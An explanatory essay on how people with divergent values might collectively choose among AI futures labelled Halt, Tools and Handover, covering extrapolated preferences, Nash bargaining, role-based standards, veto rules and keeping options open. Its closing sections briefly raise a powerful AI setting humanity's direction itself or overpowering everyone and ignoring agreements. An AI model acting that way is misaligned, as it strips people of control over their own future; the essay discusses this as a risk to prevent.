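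*Moral realists* believe that ethical questions have correct answers, which don't depend on what anyone wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill think realism makes shared beliefs more likely but doesn't ensure shared motives. The correct view might strike most people as bizarre. If believing that something is right always gives a person some motive to do it, as one theory holds, people might avoid learning truths that would call for sacrifices. On the rival theory, people can accept a moral truth without being motivated to act on it, as many do when they hear that they should give more to charity. So even if realism is true and everyone comes to hold the same moral beliefs, they could still prefer different futures.

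*Anti-realists* deny that there are such independent answers. On a common version of this view, what is good for a person to pursue depends on what she would want after ideal reflection. This brings morality closer to what people are motivated to do, but gives less reason to expect different people to converge. Even if two people both became utilitarians and cared only about pleasure, they could still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which kinds of mind to create. Moorhouse and MacAskill call open questions like these "free parameters".

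If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they will agree on all ten about 35% of the time. With fifty questions, the figure is about 0.5%. Real moral views come in clusters, so answers aren't independent and these figures are probably too low. A group choosing among Halt, Tools and Handover also wouldn't need to settle all fifty questions. This calculation is therefore a much stronger argument against agreement on one detailed goal for the whole future than against agreement on a few broad limits.

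In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse lists several views that would justify trusting the processes that guide the future, including the hope that these processes will converge on whatever is truly valuable. He thinks these views are "less tenable than they first appear" but "not totally doomed".

### Would cruelty survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, argues in the forum post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) that even ruthless leaders would probably create a good world if they had unlimited time, knowledge and security. He thinks dictators do many of their worst acts to stay in power and would have no reason to continue once they were safe. He adds that they have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's.

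Several people who replied were less hopeful about convergence. One suggested that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. Another possibility was that a religious zealot who learns there is no God might still feel that a just world has people suffering in hell, even without the belief that originally supported that wish.

Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has ever reflected under these conditions. Even if Habryka is right, people's preferences might not converge. His claim is about whether each person's ideal world would be good, and those worlds could all be good but still incompatible. He accepts that people might "radically diverge" as they reflect and change themselves.

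### The procedure helps choose the goal

What a person would want after reflection may depend on the order in which she meets the arguments, though both sides in that debate speak as if there were one answer. Suppose the nurse first hears that work matters only for what it produces, and finds this persuasive. When someone later tells her that practising a difficult skill is part of a good life, she dismisses it as nostalgia and settles on Handover. If she had heard the argument about skill first, she might have dismissed the other as shallow and settled on Tools. In either case she has heard both arguments and is content with her conclusion.

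Commenters on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 reply to Habryka, argued about a milder case. Most people dislike beer at first, but some learn to enjoy it. People who never acquire the taste don't miss it, and those who do are glad they did, so both outcomes are stable. One commenter objected that such differences only show that people haven't finished thinking, because a perfect reasoner would reconsider earlier arguments in light of later ones.

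The order in which a person receives evidence shouldn't affect their conclusion. If one test result doubles the odds that people can control strong AI and another triples them, the odds rise sixfold in either order, because each result has a definite weight that doesn't depend on when it arrives. It is far from clear that an argument about the value of skilled work has such a weight. If it doesn't, going back over two such arguments may only confirm the view a person already holds.

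Philosophers raised similar problems for ideal-preference theories before anyone applied those theories to AI. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel considers an ideal adviser who must know what every possible life is like. But Amish life is quite different for someone who knows of no alternative than for someone who has already tried a hundred other lives. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives would avoid this problem, but she would then need all the memories back at once, and it is doubtful that a single mind could weigh them.

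In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies correcting people's preferences. People prefer to ask the time of someone with a good watch because a good watch tracks the time. If there is an independent truth about value, well-informed people may track it better. If people's preferences make things valuable, there is nothing for them to track, and it is harder to explain why an informed preference should overrule a person's actual one. An anti-realist could answer that people want to correct their own mistakes, as Fred would about the box. That justifies the corrections people would welcome, but those are mostly the short-distance ones.

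The outcome could depend on which corrections the AI makes. If it corrected only the nurse's factual errors, it might find that she wants Tools. If it also let her experience twenty years in each future, it might find that she wants Handover. Both procedures fit the phrase "if we knew more". Applied to billions of people, they could produce different collective goals even if everyone voted honestly and the votes were counted correctly.

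Yudkowsky acknowledged that programmers choose the starting point, that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable results, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He was willing to accept any of those results if the world it produced was a good place to live.

He also let programmers, within strict limits, try other definitions of what humanity wants if the first gave no coherent answer. They could vary how far to extrapolate and choose between two orders of evaluation. If they disliked a result, he would allow about three attempts in all, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Searching through sixteen versions for one they liked would give them four bits. These limits reduce how much programmers can rig the result, but programmers who keep the first definition that yields agreement have still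 selected for agreement, and a different definition might have shown that people remain divided.

Yudkowsky later suggested that people could commit to CEV before anyone knows its output, when agreement is easier because nobody can yet object that it favours a rival. But as with a world referendum, supporters of Halt and Tools might both sign up only because each side expects to win, and their unanimity would then be spurious.

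## Choosing a direction without one shared goal

People who will never agree on a goal still make decisions together. Rival parties pass budgets, and neighbours with different religions share a street. People could try to settle the direction of AI in similar ways, without agreeing on one ranking of futures. They could bargain, set standards for particular uses, rule some things out, or postpone choices they couldn't undo. Someone would still have to be able to enforce the result.

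### Bargaining between people who keep their values

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first advanced AI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most of their habitats. Each side values winning at 100 points and losing at 0. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 50 points.

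They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. If each side thinks this is 60% as good as victory, both do better than they would by racing, and neither has to change its values.

Several deals may be better for both sides than a fight, so they need a way to choose one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed starting from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if talks fail. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal, among those that leave neither side worse off than no deal, with the highest value of:

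(first side's score for the deal − its score for no deal) × (second side's score for the deal − its score for no deal)

Suppose supporters of Halt and supporters of Handover each have a 50% chance of winning if they fight, so failing to reach a deal is worth 50 to each side. Only three deals are workable, and all are versions of Tools.

| Limits on AI | Halt supporters' score | Handover supporters' score | Product of gains |
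|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 85 | 10 × 35 = 350 |
| Moderate | 70 | 70 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| Strict | 80 | 55 | 30 × 5 = 150 |

Nash's solution is moderate limits. His method doesn't require anyone to compare how strongly the two sides feel. If Halt supporters doubled all their scores, every product would double and moderate limits would still win. The method therefore avoids having to set the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, but its result depends on what happens if the two sides don't reach a deal.

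### When trade serves most views

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people's values will converge and put more hope in trade. Trade works best when people want different things. For example, most people might want a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way, while a utilitarian minority wants to fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. If each group gets the region it cares about, both get nearly everything they want. People can also gain from trade if they differ in patience or attitude to risk, or if one arrangement, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise, serves two aims.

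Trade achieves much less if both sides value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and want to use the same resources in different ways. Similar values can make a deal harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob.

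Another obstacle they name is that a few people may hold all the power, leaving no one to bargain for most views. A majority may also ban something that matters only to a minority. Tomasik adds that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may trade it for something else they hold sacred. An offer of a large income under Handover might insult a nurse who sees caring for the sick as a calling.

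Halt, Tools and Handover are also harder to keep separate than galaxies are. One country could keep Halt while its neighbour adopts Handover, but only if the neighbour's AI stayed out of its markets and computer networks. On a shared planet, bargaining seems more likely to produce some version of Tools with concessions to both sides. Bargaining could still lead to Halt or Handover if the winners could offer the losers enough in return.

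### Threats and starting points

Changing the disagreement point, what each side gets without a deal, can change which deal is chosen, even if nobody's values change. For example, each side's score for no deal might equal its percentage chance of winning a fight.

| Halt supporters' chance of winning | Scores for no deal (Halt, Handover) | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70, 30 | Strict limits |
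| 50% | 50, 50 | Moderate limits |
| 30% | 30, 70 | Light limits |

Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power, no matter how strongly people believe everyone deserves an equal say. People with no power, including those not yet born, get only what the bargainers choose to give them.

Overconfidence can prevent a deal. In the AI race described earlier, each bloc gave itself an 85% chance of winning. If the supporters of Halt and Handover were equally confident, each side would value going without a deal at 85, and none of the three deals would satisfy both sides.

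One side can also improve its position with threats. Suppose Handover supporters say they will release a dangerous AI if talks fail, and this lowers the value of no deal for Halt supporters from 50 to 20. If the value of no deal for Handover supporters stays the same, the products become 1,400 for light limits, 1,000 for moderate limits and 300 for strict limits. Handover supporters now get light limits, their favourite deal, which is worth 15 points more to them, even though they may not want to carry out the threat.

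Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, because he cares about them and she doesn't. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. If Alice carries out her threat, the harm could outweigh much of what trade achieves, especially on moral views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness. Scrupulous people are also at a disadvantage, because they may be less willing to make threats.

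Bargaining therefore needs an authority that can enforce deals and punish extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts much more reliable, but they aren't sure that every side would accept a legal system that prevents threats, or that such a system would last.

### Standards for particular roles

People could decide how AI should behave in each job it does, instead of bargaining over the whole future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards. For example, self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and personal assistants would help their users without harming others. If the nurse couldn't decide whether to retrain because her options were incomparable, a good assistant would help her understand them and leave the choice to her.

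They argue that current training methods already work somewhat like this. Raters who judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful apply a standard for assistants rather than report everything they want from life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea of one benevolent AI that satisfies humanity's combined preferences. They argue that planning for everyone would take too much computation, and that no company or government able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. They think a "tyranny of creator values" is more likely.

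*Contractualism* holds that rules are justified if the people they affect could agree to them on fair terms. A majority might enjoy an AI that copies published stories, but authors could reasonably object and might deserve a veto. An AI can't arrange a fair negotiation before everything it does, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems approximate the agreement people would reach, balancing accuracy against the time and computation available. For example, a hospital's AI could follow a fixed rule when booking appointments, but consider the likely objections of patients and staff before changing who gets treated first.

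An approximated agreement is a guess about what people would accept, so it shares some of the problems of extrapolated preferences. Someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, such as a Halt supporter's objection to losing control of the economy, or the objection of a patient with an incurable disease to halting the research that might save him.

Role-based standards suit Tools best, because under Tools people define what AI does. But these standards could also lead to Handover without anyone choosing it. A hospital might approve one system that reads scans, another that sets doses and a third that runs the wards. Even if each system met its standard, the hospital could eventually have no work left for its nurses. Regulators could reserve some jobs for people, but they would need a view about the future as a whole to decide how many.

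Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that well-designed institutions will deter developers from breaking the rules. If people can't agree on standards for a system that hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own system. For systems that could harm everyone, the authors hope the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

### Many communities with different standards

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, treat disagreement as permanent. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree. They borrow the image of a quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities with different values are the patches, which courts, customs and legislatures stitch together. People don't have to like the rules for this to work.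 Some obey a court out of respect, others out of habit or fear of punishment.

They recommend four principles for AI:

- Systems should know enough about their setting to behave appropriately in it.
- Communities should be able to shape the systems they use.
- Systems should keep adjusting as people approve or disapprove of what they do.
- Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over AI, with no single centre in charge.

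A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support. Leibo and colleagues argue that a single AI used in every setting has to be bland enough to be acceptable in the strictest one.

They cite research on disagreements that survive education and time to think, which is a good reason not to count on convergence. But they also refuse to assume convergence on factual questions, because communities differ in what they accept as evidence. This goes too far for AI safety, since whether an off switch works doesn't depend on what a community accepts as evidence.

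Under this approach, a religious community could keep AI out of its schools and hospitals while the next city adopted Tools. Handover is harder to confine to one place. If AI ran most of the world's economy, a town that opted out would still depend on AI for food and medicine. Leibo and colleagues want institutions that stop any one group or system from dominating the rest. That would rule out a Handover controlled by one company, and perhaps any Handover that left people unable to challenge the AI.

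People also need a way to leave communities that mistreat them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a right to leave requires somewhere to go and an authority strong enough to protect those who want to. Nobody could opt out of that authority, so the communities would have to agree on at least some common rules.

### Agreeing on what to prevent

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also observes that people agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing. The American polls fit this pattern, because majorities rejected several futures without agreeing on one to pursue. Yudkowsky similarly required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

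In the 1990s Sunstein, the legal scholar who studied group polarisation, described *incompletely theorised agreements*, in which people accept a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, some people may want to protect an endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, and others because the species might yield medicines. Similarly, the Cautious, the Builders and the Distrustful could all support banning AI that nobody can switch off. The Cautious fear the machines, the Builders want to be able to fix mistakes, and the Distrustful worry about the machines' owners.

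These reasons differ but don't contradict each other, so this isn't spurious unanimity like the agreement on Mongin's bridge. But the ban may not settle new cases. If a company invented a switch that only it could use, the Builders might be satisfied, but the Distrustful would not be. Leibo and colleagues make a similar point about preventing human extinction. Nearly everyone supports this in the abstract, but any actual policy raises disputes about what sacrifices to accept and who should make them.

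*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) proposes a formal way to decide which options to rule out. People report how much they like each option and which ones they find acceptable. A rule then identifies every option that has *collective consent*, and someone else makes the final choice from these. The paper gives three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it puts a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

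They favour a rule called the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*, which covers lack of support and harm to minorities. A group can block an option if none of its members accepts it and:

people in the group ÷ people who accept the option > 1 − share of all options that every member prefers to it

Larger groups can block more options, and a group can most easily block options that all its members rank near the bottom. The rule always blocks an option that fewer than half of people accept.

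Suppose the Cautious, the Builders and the Distrustful are equal in number and keep their original rankings, and each group rejects only its last choice. One-third of people reject Handover and two-thirds accept it, so the left side is 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2. The Cautious prefer two of the three futures to Handover, so the right side is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The left side is larger, so the Cautious can block Handover. By the same calculation, the Builders can block Halt and the Distrustful can block Tools, so no future has collective consent.

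If the Distrustful come to trust Tools and move it up to second place, everyone accepts Tools and nobody can block it. The Cautious can still block Handover, and the other two groups can block Halt, so only Tools has consent. If the Cautious pretended to like Tools least, they could block it, but they would lose their power to block Handover and still wouldn't get Halt.

Whoever writes the list of options can still influence the result. Suppose a designer replaces Handover with eight slightly different versions. The Builders and the Distrustful accept every version, but the Cautious all oppose them and rank them in the same order. The Cautious can now block only the four versions they like least, because they no longer prefer most of the options on the list to the other four versions.

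Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including OpenAI's CoVal project, surveys about real elections and choices between kidney patients. They compared their rule with two simpler ones:

- A rule that approved anything at least half of people accepted often failed to protect minorities. In 50 of 319 CoVal cases and 37 of 60 kidney cases, it approved an option that a minority could have blocked with a veto in proportion to its size.
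- A rule that gave groups only proportional vetoes approved options that fewer than half of people accepted, in all nine election surveys and all 60 kidney cases.

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never made either mistake. Its mathematical properties guarantee this, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules go wrong. However, it approved options that some people rejected even though everyone accepted another option. The researchers prevent this by adding a final step that compares the remaining options in pairs.

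They assume that people answer honestly, and their data concern much smaller choices than the one between AI futures. A list of acceptable futures also has no effect unless a government, or several acting together, can stop people from building the others. If the list is empty, continued development may bring Handover closer while people look for a better option, and a moratorium during that time gives Halt supporters what they want.

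### Keeping options open

People who disagree about which future is best might still agree to postpone the choice. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) suggests aiming for an intermediate society from which people could still reach many good futures. Such a society would have little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and institutions that help people debate what they value. The essay compares this to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career.

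Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that Handover is worth 100 points and a 40% chance that it is worth 0. She gives Tools 50 points. If she has to choose now, she prefers Handover, which has an expected score of 60. But if she will know in ten years how good Handover would be, waiting under Tools is worth:

(0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 50) − cost of waiting = 80 − cost of waiting

She should wait if ten years of delay would lose fewer than 20 points. The calculation assumes that Handover will still be possible in ten years and she will have learned enough to judge it. Delay can also harm some people irreversibly, such as those who die of diseases that stronger AI would have cured.

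Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about who governs space, slowing the rapid growth in AI capabilities, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes that such institutions expire after a fixed period unless renewed. It cites Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries founded Intelsat under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

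This approach would permit a moratorium with an end date, but not a permanent Halt. It would permit Tools, and perhaps a trial of Handover in one industry. An off switch wouldn't be enough to make a larger trial reversible. After thirty years without human nurses, a hospital could switch off its machines and have nobody able to care for the patients.

Someone would also have to keep the options open. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes the paradox that people might first have to make irreversible decisions, such as creating a powerful global authority, to make the world safe enough for a long period of reflection. That authority might then refuse to give up its power, or decide for everyone when the reflection should end.

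### Whoever acts first

Refusing to choose a goal could favour whoever acts first. While people bargain, set standards or wait, a company could build Handover anyway, or a powerful AI might set the direction itself.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can produce a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's example is farming, which left early farmers hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. But farmland could feed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move, die or take up farming. AI companies could face similar pressure if each expected its rivals to automate everything.

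Assadi thinks three things could prevent such an outcome: a world government, strong cooperation between states or other powerful groups, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. A society that could defend itself easily could ignore its competitors. Suppose each has a 50% chance of arising if the others don't. The chance of none arising is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If competition always determines the future in their absence, the chance of an unchosen future is at least that high.

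A shared goal wouldn't remove this danger. Two companies could both rank Tools first and still race towards Handover because neither trusted the other to stop. A declared goal might even make a race worse, because a company could claim that it had to win on humanity's behalf. Assadi also counts a future as chosen if it is a compromise that the leading powers could have reached by bargaining. On that definition, humanity could choose its direction without a single ranking.

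Societies don't always choose the most competitive option, either. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although he thinks this makes them less competitive. But he warns that modern societies may be unusually free to make such choices because they are rich and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to take over.

Leibo and colleagues describe two obstacles to collective action. In the start-up problem, nobody acts for fear that others won't join. In the free-rider problem, some benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Conditional agreements could help with the start-up problem. For example, a country could sign a five-year pause that takes effect only when its main rivals sign too. Preventing free-riding would take inspections and penalties.

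These replies work only while several groups are strong enough to stop one another. A company or AI that could overpower everyone else could ignore a bargain, a safety standard, a minority veto or an expiry date as easily as it could ignore a collective goal. People who disagree about Halt, Tools and Handover therefore share a reason to prevent any one group from gaining that much power, since each of them could lose to it.
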